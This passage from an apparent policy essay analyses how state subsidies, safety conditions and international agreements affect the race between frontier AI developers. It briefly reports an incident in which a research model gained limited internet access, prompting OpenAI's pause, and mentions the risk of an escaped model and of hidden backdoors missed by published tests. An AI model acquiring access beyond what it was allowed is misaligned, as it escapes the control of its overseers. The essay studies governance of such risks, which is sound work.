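Because of these clauses, subsidies could weaken safety at companies that do not receive them. If a government helped a new developer build a model with dangerous abilities, and the developer released it with weak safeguards, OpenAI could consider lowering its own. A champion two years behind the frontier would not have this effect, because the leaders' rules concern abilities that its models do not yet have. The clauses only permit a developer to lower its safeguards, and it might never do so. Including them may also be more honest than making an unconditional promise that the company would break under pressure.

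Anthropic also expects its spending to depend on what its rivals do. In its September 2026 disclosure of compute use, it said that its figures would probably shift if developers agreed to slow down together. Mowshowitz similarly concluded from the company's securities filing that it would accept outside evaluators by itself but would slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Anthropic also told investors that the regulation it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors" (Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). It acknowledged in the same filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), so awareness of the danger is evidently not enough to make a developer slow down alone.

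People who had tested OpenAI's models told the Financial Times in April 2025 that staff and outside groups sometimes had only days to test new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The testers blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, which could explain part of the change. OpenAI received no large subsidy during that period, so testing times can fall without one.

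### When developers accepted a cost

Some developers have given up time or performance for safety despite strong competition. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had already announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

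Pausing for eleven days is a real sacrifice when competitors are close. For a racing lab in Gan's model, a pause that long is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least about 3 percentage points. OpenAI may have thought the danger was that large, but it also had selfish reasons to stop, since an escaped model could have brought lawsuits and investigations. The pause followed an incident, and OpenAI resumed once it had changed its controls. This is good evidence that a leading developer will stop briefly for a visible problem of its own, but weaker evidence that one would wait months over a danger that has not yet appeared.

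The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

The method suits a model that anyone can download. Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, on 4 November. Users can undo the training that makes the model refuse requests, and the company can't monitor what they do next. Adding knowledge the model never learned is harder, though a determined attacker could train the model on the missing material. The sacrifice doesn't seem to have hurt Moonshot much commercially. In early December its model led all downloadable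 models on a widely used index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Whether this counts for or against subsidies depends on who funds Moonshot. Its best-known investors, Alibaba and Tencent, are private companies, and it is not an obvious state champion. But Chinese cities subsidize compute for local AI companies, and state funds sometimes invest alongside private ones, so Moonshot may have had some public help. The case shows that a developer chasing the leaders can still choose a safer model, but not how state support would affect that choice.

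### Experiments with race games

Because companies reveal so little, researchers have also simulated races in experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people recruited online and had each play a company developing a technology. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. If both chose safe development, each earned 1 point that round, and if both chose unsafe development, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6.

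The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine rounds. The player in front at the end received a prize of 100, or the two split it if they were level. A winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen it, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table shows what players could expect if each made the same choice in every round.

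| Maximum risk | Both safe (each) | Unsafe player against a safe one | Safe player against an unsafe one | Both unsafe (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At a 10% risk, a player does better by developing unsafely whatever the other player does, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At the higher risks, a player does better by developing safely if it expects its rival to do so, but if it expects an unsafe rival, it still does better by developing unsafely than by playing safe throughout.

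Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people who disliked risk in general would choose unsafe development less often, but neither prediction held. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from 172 pairs, and the clearest was imitation. When two players were level and one had just played safe, an unsafe move by the other raised the odds that the safe player would choose unsafe next by about 83%, enough to turn a 50% chance into 65%.

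The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had played safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. After a player had gained ground with an unsafe move against a safe rival, a bigger lead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. Domingos and Han found all these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

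In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. They compared the first five rounds of 60 plays by each of seven models with the first five rounds of 340 plays by people.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini models (three) | 73% to 83% |

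These rates don't measure how careful the developers are or how safe their models are in normal use. They depend heavily on the prompt. Among models given a full range of instructions about risk, moving from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Models may also play without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not report the same full test for the seven models in the table.

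The experiments also included races with three, four and five players, which resemble what happens when a subsidy adds competitors. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of players increased. But the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these results don't isolate the effect of competition.

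Even a perfect version of this game would be weak evidence about how companies behave. Participants decide alone within minutes, for a small payment, and know the exact odds of failure. A developer has to consider staff who object, investors who want revenue, regulators, and a reputation that lasts for years, and nobody knows its odds of failure. In the game, only a winner can suffer a setback, and it hurts nobody else. A real developer could cause a disaster even while in last place, and most of the victims would be people outside the company.

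Neither experiment included a subsidy. Domingos and Han kept the competition the same and changed only the risk. A more relevant game would give one player extra steps or cheaper safe moves halfway through and record how both players responded. In some rounds, the player would receive this help only on condition of choosing safe development. Such a game would at least test whether the mechanisms in the race models affect people's choices.

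## Can conditions on support protect safety spending?

A government that worries about safety could set safety terms that a company must meet to receive or keep support, which economists call conditionality. In the 1960s South Korea gave cheap credit and tax breaks to companies that met export targets, which officials could check fairly easily. Safety spending is much harder to check, and a developer can often meet a condition on paper while spending little more than it would have anyway.

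### How much extra safety does a grant buy?

Suppose a developer always spends 20% of its total budget on safety and the rest on capability. With a budget of 100, it spends 20 on safety. The government then gives it another 20 that it may spend only on safety, which raises its budget to 120 and its safety spending to 24. The developer spends the whole grant on safety, adds 4 of its own money, and moves the other 16 it had been spending on safety to capability. An auditor who followed the grant would find that all of it went to safety, even though safety spending rose by only 4.

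The government could instead match the developer's own safety spending one for one. The developer still puts in 20, the government adds 20, and safety spending reaches 40.

| Support | Cost to the state | Safety spending | Capability spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Earmarked grant | 20 | 24 | 96 |
| One-for-one match | 20 | 40 | 80 |

The two policies cost the same, but the match adds five times as much safety spending. It halves the price the developer pays for safety, while a small earmarked grant is hardly different from cash. An earmark matters only if the grant exceeds what the developer would have chosen to spend on safety, which in this example means a grant above 25. A grant of 40 would bring safety spending to 40, but it would cost twice as much as the match and let the developer spend all 100 of its own funds on capability.

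The match's advantage depends on the developer doing more safety work when it gets cheaper. A developer that wants safety to be a fifth of all its work would put in about 11 and receive another 11 in matching funds, for a total of 22. Each public dollar would then add 20 cents of safety spending, the same as with the earmarked grant.

A government could also give the earmarked grant on condition that the developer keeps spending 20 of its own money on safety. American school funding has a similar rule, under which districts must use certain federal grants to supplement local money, not replace it. The rule works while budgets are stable. But if the developer's budget doubles to 200, it would spend 40 on safety without the grant. With the grant it spends 44, of which 24 is its own, so it meets the condition and the grant again adds only 4. For a company growing as fast as the leading AI developers,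 the condition would have to set a share of the budget instead of an amount.

Rivalry could lower the 20% share that the developer wants to spend on safety. The earmarked grant raises capability spending from 80 to 96, and a competitor may respond by speeding up. If that pressure leads the developer to want only 15% for safety, it would choose to spend 18 of its 120, but the earmark would require it to spend 20, the same as before the grant. Under the match, safety spending would still be 30 if the share fell to 15%, but it would return to 20 if the share fell to 10%, with the government paying half.

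### What the state has to observe

Every kind of condition requires the government to know something about the developer, and a developer can usually exploit whatever the government doesn't know.

| Instrument | What the state must observe | How a developer could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Earmarked grant | What the developer would have spent without the grant | Move its own safety money elsewhere |
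| Matching grant | How much of its own money goes to safety | Relabel ordinary work as safety |
| Safety compute | What each computing job is for | Run its existing safety jobs on the state's chips |
| Payment after an audit | Whether it did the required work, and how well | Do well only on what auditors check |
| Repayment on breach | A breach clear enough to prove in court | Negotiate a waiver |
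| Government shares with votes | The company's plans, before it acts on them | Keep safety decisions away from shareholders |

Matching creates the strongest temptation to relabel other work as safety, because under a one-for-one match a developer gets back half the cost of anything it can call safety, such as training a model to follow instructions. Jensen and colleagues point out a related problem with safety compute: developers can use the same chips to improve performance, so even a funder who knows everything about them faces moral hazard. They suggest studying contracts that give a developer a compute discount in return for a promised level of safety, but do not model them.

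Payment after an audit protects the taxpayer better than payment in advance, but the developer has to finance the work first. A rich company can do this easily, but one short of cash may not be able to, and evidence from other industries suggests that money helps safety most at companies short of cash. Paying in stages reduces the problem. ARPA-E, the US agency that funds risky energy research, pays out its awards in phases, requires companies to share some costs and can withdraw funding from projects that miss their targets.

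Shares give a government influence only if they come with rights. When the United States took its stake in Intel in August 2025, Intel announced that the government would have no board seat or special access to information, and would vote with the board on most matters. Two months earlier, the government had obtained a "golden share" in US Steel as a condition of approving its purchase by Nippon Steel. That share lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government block the release of a model that had not finished its safety tests, but this would protect safety only as long as the government gave the tests priority over getting the model released.

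Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023), in *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, classify conditions in four ways.

- They ask what behaviour a condition targets. It may require affordable access to the product, steer the company toward a social goal, give the state a share of profits or make the company reinvest them.
- They distinguish fixed terms, which apply to everyone, from terms that officials negotiate with each company.
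- They look at how the state and the company divide the gains if a project succeeds and the losses if it fails.
- They ask whether the terms are measurable, and who checks them.

Safety conditions belong mainly with those that steer companies toward a social goal, although a government could also require a developer to reinvest profits in safety research. Fixed terms are harder to lobby against, but governments can update negotiated terms as testing changes.

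Mazzucato and Rodrik advise governments to set a clear goal and let companies decide how to reach it, because a long list of detailed conditions can stifle innovation. One ARPA-E program aimed for batteries that cost less than $100 per kilowatt-hour, which officials can check. The advice is difficult to follow for AI safety, because officials cannot see whether a model would have caused a catastrophe in a situation that never arose. They end up specifying tests, staff and compute instead, which is the kind of detail that Mazzucato and Rodrik warn against.

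Their case studies illustrate the range of conditions but don't measure how well conditions work in general. One draws on a careful evaluation of British grants for investment in poorer regions. Raising the maximum subsidy by 10 percentage points increased manufacturing employment by 10%, with the effect concentrated in smaller companies. Larger companies took the money without changing much. This is another reason to expect that leading AI developers would do little extra in return for subsidies unless the terms are strict.

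### Should governments reward caution or punish haste?

A condition can reward developers that take care or punish those that do not. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) compared rewards and punishments in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, using a race model much like the game that Domingos and Han later had people play. As in that game, unsafe developers move faster but may lose everything they have gained. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

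If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the outcome depends on their risk of disaster. Below 33%, developers as a group earn more when all are unsafe. Above 78%, they turn to safe development without any incentive. Between these levels, developers would all be better off if everyone were safe, but an unsafe developer beats a safe one, so others copy it.

Han and colleagues then let safe developers punish an unsafe competitor by slowing it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities, or reward a safe one by speeding it up, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

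In the middle range of risk, punishment usually reduced unsafe development at least as much as rewards did. Punishment could work even when the punisher lost as much speed as its target, whereas a reward worked only if the recipient gained more speed than the giver lost. Rewards did better only when the giver lost a lot of speed and the recipient gained much more. In one such case, the reward added 3 to a safe competitor's normal speed of 1 and slowed the giver by 1.5. Developers that gave rewards could then displace unsafe ones at any risk above 44%. But safe developers that gave no rewards earned more than those that did. As they took over, the rewards disappeared and unsafe development could return.

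When risk was low, punishment could suppress fast development that would have left the group better off. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, and found that rewards did not cause it. They concluded that rewards are the safer choice while nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that punishment is stronger once people know the risk is high.

The conclusion about unknown risks depends on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If most of the harm fell on other people, fast and unsafe development could be bad for society even at a risk well below 33%, and punishing it would less often count as over-regulation. The case for starting with rewards is therefore weaker for the catastrophes people fear most from AI than for failures that mainly hurt the developer.

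The model also has no government, although Jensen and colleagues describe it as a study of taxes and subsidies. Unlike the developers in the model, a state can fine a developer without slowing itself down. The nearest public equivalent of the model's reward is extra compute for developers that pass safety checks. This makes careful developers faster, which may put more pressure on everyone else, while a fine or a delayed licence slows the race.

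### When measured safety replaces the rest

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that paying for results can backfire when a job has several parts and only some are measurable. A teacher paid for test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity or good behaviour. The better the pay for the measured part, the more money the teacher gives up by spending an hour on anything else. If the unmeasured part is important enough, the employer may do best to pay a fixed salary and ignore the test scores, even if the tests measure their subject perfectly.

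A safety condition could have the same effect. Suppose a developer has 50 researchers improving its scores on published safety tests and 50 searching for hidden faults. The government offers a large payment for higher scores, so the developer moves 30 researchers from searching for faults to improving scores. Its safety spending stays the same and its scores rise, but it becomes less likely to find a backdoor that no published test would trigger.

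Holmström and Milgrom's analysis also suggests giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, so that a strong incentive for one does not draw effort from the other. A government could pay the developer for completing agreed tests and give outside researchers steady funding to look for whatever the tests miss. The developer would have to give those researchers access to the model as a condition of its support. The government could also restrict the activity that competes with safety instead of rewarding safety. A rule that a supported model stays unreleased until outside testers finish would remove much of the gain from rushing them. Both approaches need testers whose income doesn't depend on a quick or favourable result.

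### When the state cannot walk away

In the late 1970s, the Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that state enterprises in socialist economies kept spending after they ran out of money because they expected the government to cover their losses. He called this a soft budget constraint. In *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995), Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed that a lender who cares only about money can also end up covering a borrower's losses.

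Suppose a government lends a developer 100 for a data center on condition that the developer tests every model for ten weeks, but the developer tests for only two. If the government ends its support, it can recover 30 by selling the chips. If it lends another 20 to finish the data center, it will eventually get back 60, or 40 after subtracting the new loan. The first 100 is already spent and 40 is more than 30, so the government continues, even though it would never have agreed at the start to lend 120 and get back 60. The developer can predict this, so it has little reason to take the condition seriously.

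A national champion has an even better chance of rescue, since the government also values jobs, prestige and military uses. Mazzucato and Rodrik describe how South Korea's industrial groups came to be considered "too big to fail" and sometimes needed massive bailouts. Intel is a more recent example. Its CHIPS Act contract allowed the government to reclaim money and share in unexpectedly high profits. In August 2025, when Intel was short of cash, the company announced that the government would drop both terms for the $2.2 billion already paid to Intel. Taxpayers got shares in return, but the deal still removed conditions from a company that the government did not want to lose.

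A smaller penalty is more credible, because a government that would never bankrupt its champion might still withhold 5% of a payment, particularly if the contract makes the deduction automatic. The government can also keep more of the money for later instalments, so that it loses less if it stops funding the company. Supporting several developers helps too, because none of them is then indispensable. South Korea's government has dropped two of the AI teams it was supporting, although not for breaching safety terms.

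Dewatripont and Maskin found that dividing credit among many lenders makes a refusal to refinance more believable. The original lender has less reason to monitor a troubled project closely if part of the benefit goes to someone else, so rescuing the project becomes less profitable. But divided lenders may also abandon slow projects worth finishing. Safety research can be slow, so a funder that cuts off every late project could end up supporting mostly quick tests.

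### When only one country's developer slows down

A government's conditions apply only to the companies that accept its support. If a country makes its own champion wait, a less careful foreign developer can take the lead.

The government can pay its champion to wait, but this is expensive. In the opening example, two developers share a market worth 100. If a developer that cuts its tests expects to lose 10 from a failed model, the government must pay its champion just over 20, a fifth of the market's value, to keep testing. If the market were worth 200 and the expected loss stayed at 10, the payment would be just over 50. These sums are far larger than the grants that governments now give AI developers. The payment also does nothing to slow the rival or make it more careful.

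The problem is smaller for conditions that add expense but not delay. A government could pay for better protection against theft, monitoring after release or extra testers working in parallel, and the developer would fall only slightly behind its rivals. It could also set the same terms for all its domestic champions, which would remove much of the disadvantage in the American case.

One country's caution can also reduce risk even if no other country follows. In Gan's model of three racing labs, near-total restraint by one lab lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. A common rule lowered it much more, but a government deciding alone has to compare acting alone with doing nothing.

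### What American conditions have required

The CHIPS Act of 2022 shows how strict a government can be about a condition it cares about. For ten years, companies that take its grants may not significantly expand chipmaking in China or other countries of concern, or do certain joint research with entities linked to those countries' governments. The Commerce Department can reclaim the whole grant from a company that breaks these limits. A 2023 rule defined a significant expansion of an advanced factory as an increase of more than 5% in its capacity.

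The act also bars companies from spending the grants on dividends or on buying back their own shares. Since money is interchangeable, this restriction has the same weakness as an earmarked grant for safety. The first funding round added a profit-sharing rule that required recipients of large grants to pay some money back if their projects earned much more than they had forecast. Mazzucato and Rodrik noted that the act left unclear what would happen if an audit found a discrepancy, except under the terms on China.

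The limit on expansion is practical to enforce because a chip factory is large, expensive and hard to hide, and its capacity can be measured. A duty to test an AI model properly has none of these advantages. A condition on something countable would be easier to enforce, such as giving an outside laboratory access to the model for at least 60 days before release. This would guarantee time for testing but not the quality of the tests.

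In January 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden signed an order that attached security terms to support for AI itself. It directed the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land for very large AI data centers. Developers would have to pay the full construction cost, arrange enough new clean power, meet security standards and evaluate the national security implications of the models they developed there. Few other programs have made model evaluation a condition of cheap access to a scarce input.

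President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, before any developer could have built a data center under its terms. His replacement order also offered federal land and added the possibility of loans, grants and tax incentives, but it did not require developers to evaluate their models. A day later the Energy Department named four sites for data centers. Congress wrote the CHIPS Act's limits on China into law, which makes them harder to remove than conditions in an executive order.

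The land order might have achieved little even if it had lasted. A company accepts a condition only if the support is worth more to it than the condition costs. If a federal site saves a developer $100 million but the required evaluations cost it $200 million by delaying a model, the developer will build on private land. Strict conditions on modest support will therefore mostly attract companies that were already careful or that badly need the help. To bind the leading developers, a government has to offer something they can't easily get elsewhere, such as an export licence, or impose the rule on every company, supported or not. The current American export program controls something valuable, but its terms do not require tests for dangerous abilities.

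### When the state wants fewer restrictions

Governments can also use their power to make a developer drop its own safety limits. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed work such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon demanded the right to use the company's Claude models "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

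On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage government systems, and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. He told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Competition weakened Anthropic's position because the government could threaten to replace it with a developer that asked for fewer restrictions.

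Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with it. The Pentagon formally made the designation in March. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business as a result (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). If so, the threatened business with other customers was worth far more than the original agreement.

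Courts have disagreed about whether the government acted legally. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had backed away from its main argument, that Anthropic might have secret access to Claude on military systems. Lin also found it inconsistent that Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security days before he called it a threat. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

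On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority found it reasonable for Hegseth to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, had similarly argued that Lin's decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This concern is stronger for a model that its developer can switch off than for the version the Pentagon used. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's restrictions on that version were only contractual, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

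Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

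The dispute was about how the military could use a model, and nothing in it shows that Anthropic cut its spending on safety. It does show how much pressure a government can put on a developer. A government could use the same pressure to enforce a condition on testing, but a developer that depends on government support has to consider that a later administration may use that pressure to demand fewer precautions. The government's attitude to a company can also change quickly. In November 2026, with the case still in court, the same administration was expected to include Anthropic among its AI champions, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (2026).

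## Could governments agree to limit the race?

Governments could avoid the disadvantage of restraining only their own champions by agreeing to restrain all of them. They could cap subsidies, set a common safety rule, limit how fast developers move, or share technology in exchange for restraint.

A cap on subsidies would stop governments from using public money to shift profit. In the earlier export example, it would raise each country's income from 11.52 to 16. But developers could still race with private money, which pays for most frontier development in the United States. A cap would also make compute more expensive for previously subsidized developers. In Jensen's model, more expensive compute reduces the chance of disaster if more capable models are much harder to make safe, but increases it if they are only slightly harder.

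A safety rule that applies to every developer removes the advantage of being careless. In the opening example, if both developers have to test for ten weeks, each earns 50 instead of 40 because neither can take sales by testing less. Developers can still compete in ways the rule does not cover, for example by putting more compute into capability research.

Governments might limit the speed of AI development by capping the compute used to train a model, or the share of compute that goes to capability research, as the common rule in Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* does. A developer that slows down under such a limit doesn't fall behind, because its rivals slow down too. This is probably the hardest kind of agreement to check, since the same chips can train a new model or serve customers.

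In a technology deal, the leading country shares some of its discoveries, and a country that is behind stops the most dangerous research in return. The leader can continue that research, but it loses part of its advantage.

### Why a government might keep its promise

No court can force the United States or China to keep such an agreement, so each has to find it worth keeping. Neither does in a single round of the subsidy game, but if the game repeats, a government that cheats may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds.

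Suppose two governments agree not to subsidize, and each will return to subsidizing permanently if the other cheats. Each country earns 16 per period while the agreement lasts. A government that cheats with the most profitable subsidy earns 18 once, then 11.52 in every later period. Let w be the weight it gives to the next period, so that if w is 0.9, an income of 10 next period is worth 9 now. The agreement lasts if

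16 ÷ (1 − w) ≥ 18 + 11.52 × w ÷ (1 − w)

The left side is the value of restraint forever, and the right side is the value of cheating now and facing punishment afterwards. Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives

16 ≥ 18 − 6.48 × w

so w must be at least 2 ÷ 6.48, or 0.31. For the earlier example of waived safety rules, the payoffs are 16, 28 and 9, and w must be at least 12 ÷ 19, or 0.63.

If cheating stays hidden for two periods, the cheat gets the higher payoff twice and the punishment starts one period later. The condition for subsidies becomes 16 ≥ 18 − 6.48 × w², so the new threshold for w is the square root of the earlier one.

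| Agreement | Both comply | Cheating | Punishment | Lowest w if rival notices after one period | Lowest w if cheating stays hidden for two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidies | 16 | 18 | 11.52 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| No waived safety rules | 16 | 28 | 9 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

A promise to keep safety rules is harder to sustain than a promise to limit subsidies, because a government gains much more by breaking it. It may also be easier to break in secret, since a regulator can quietly stop asking for test results, while a large grant usually appears in a budget.

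The weight w also depends on how likely a government thinks the race is to continue into the next period. Suppose a government values next year's income at 95% of this year's, but thinks there is a 40% chance that someone will win the race for good within the year. Its w is then 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.57, which is enough to sustain the agreement on subsidies but not the one on safety rules. Agreements therefore become more fragile as governments come to believe the race is nearly over.

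Permanent punishment is a harsh response to what might be a misunderstanding. If the governments go back to restraint after one period of punishment, the subsidy agreement still works when w is at least 0.45. The safety agreement does not work at any w, because a government gains 12 by cheating and loses only 7 in one period of punishment. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* mentions proposals for the United States and China to deter each other from racing with the much harsher threat of sabotaging or destroying data centers. This could work faster than a return to racing, but a false accusation could lead to war.

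### Technology in return for restraint

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons and in return get help with civilian nuclear power. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a similar deal for AI. Its title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and shares civilian technology.

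In the model, two countries can do research in every period. Research may produce a useful discovery, an accident that harms both countries, or both. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something new, it shares an older discovery, so the gap between the countries stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the other country starts its own research, they return to racing.

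The leader is then certain to reach transformative AI first, and the other country gets useful technology without paying to develop it. Both countries have fewer accidents because only the leader experiments, and it shares only technology it has tested.

Sharing technology would work better than paying a rival to stop racing. If the leader paid everything at once, the rival could take the money and keep racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once the rival was too far behind to catch up, and a rival that expected this would refuse the deal. Sharing technology keeps the rival close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

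The deal can fail if the gap is too small or too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the country behind would rather try to win, and if it is three or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather stop sharing. When the gap is two, a subsidy that moved either country one discovery forward would therefore end the deal.

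That example assumes that winning matters a lot and that ordinary advances bring moderate benefits. If ordinary advances bring little benefit, a country far enough behind stops racing, sometimes without any deal. If they bring very large benefits, no deal is possible, however far behind one country is. In extensions of the model, deals can hold even when neither side can observe the other perfectly.

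The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some reason for optimism. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries have the ability to build nuclear weapons but only nine have done so. However, military alliances also helped, and critics argue that civilian nuclear assistance spread knowledge useful for weapons. This problem could be worse for AI because it is harder to find technology that is safe to share. A power reactor does not explode like a bomb, but a model that helps design medicines might also help design a virus.

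The American chip deal with Qatar shares technology without asking for this kind of restraint in return.

Political conditions may matter more than the design of an agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes Boudreaux's argument that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. On this view, a similar AI treaty is unlikely until the major powers agree on what makes AI competition stable and see a benefit in joint restraint.

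An inspection agency could start small. The IAEA's safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors at first and became much more extensive later, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Critics of an AI version object that countries disagree about the risks and that software is intangible. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out that the IAEA cannot punish anyone itself. Its board can only refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An agency could still make an agreement last by detecting violations sooner. In the safety example, detecting a waiver after one period instead of two lowers the required w from 0.79 to 0.63.

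### What trade law covers

The WTO already limits subsidies for goods. Its subsidies agreement defines a subsidy as a financial contribution by a government that benefits the recipient, and limits those that favour particular companies or industries. The agreement bans subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic goods instead of imported ones. A government can challenge other subsidies if they harm its own producers.

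The WTO's services agreement is much weaker. It commits governments to negotiate on subsidies that distort trade, but they have not agreed on any general limits. A government harmed by a subsidy can ask for consultations. If a country has opened a sector to foreign companies, it may also have to treat those operating there no worse than its own, unless it has reserved the right to favour domestic companies.

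The limits on subsidies apply mainly to goods. Chips are goods, so the limits cover grants to chip factories, while renting out computing power is a service. Models are harder to classify. A model built into a robot crosses the border as part of a good. One that customers pay to use over the internet looks like a service, so cheap compute for its developer mostly escapes the limits. Governments have never settled how to treat software that customers download.

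One exception is support that depends on using domestic chips. If the US government gave subsidized loans only for packages that met the American export program's test for US content, another government could argue that the loans broke the ban on favouring domestic goods, the ban on export subsidies, or both.

Winning such a case might not achieve much. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses can appeal to this empty body and leave the dispute unresolved. China and the EU have joined a substitute system for appeals, but the United States has not.

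A new cap on AI subsidies would also need a workable definition of a subsidy. *The Economics of WTO Rules on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* (Sykes, 2003) noted that governments' legitimate activities inevitably affect companies' economic position. A new power line or a larger computer science department helps AI developers, but few people would want a treaty to forbid either. Governments would need better records too. Many do not disclose all their publicly funded AI investments, according to Aaronson, and such spending is hard to track across agencies and countries.

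### Why retaliation and strict rules can fail

A government can respond to a subsidy on imported goods with a countervailing duty, an extra tariff capped at the amount of the subsidy. The duty can fail to deter subsidies that pay for new equipment, even though a duty of $1 cancels a subsidy of $1 on each unit exported.

Suppose a factory has 100 machines, each costing $1 million a year and making 100,000 chips. The government offers to pay 10% of the cost of any additional machine. The factory adds ten machines and exports all 11 million chips it now makes. The subsidy costs $1 million, or about 9 cents per exported chip, and the importing country can charge a duty of only that much. But the subsidy lowers the cost of making each extra chip by $1, so the factory still has a reason to expand. If the government had paid 10% of the cost of all 110 machines, the duty could have been $1 per chip,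 which would have cancelled the effect.

When a few exporters compete on quantity, a small enough subsidy for new equipment can shift profit to the companies that receive it, even if the importing country charges the maximum duty. Governments give this kind of subsidy when they pay for new data centers or chip factories. The duty also has no effect in other countries, where American and Chinese companies compete for the same customers, and customs officers can't charge it on a model that people use over the internet.

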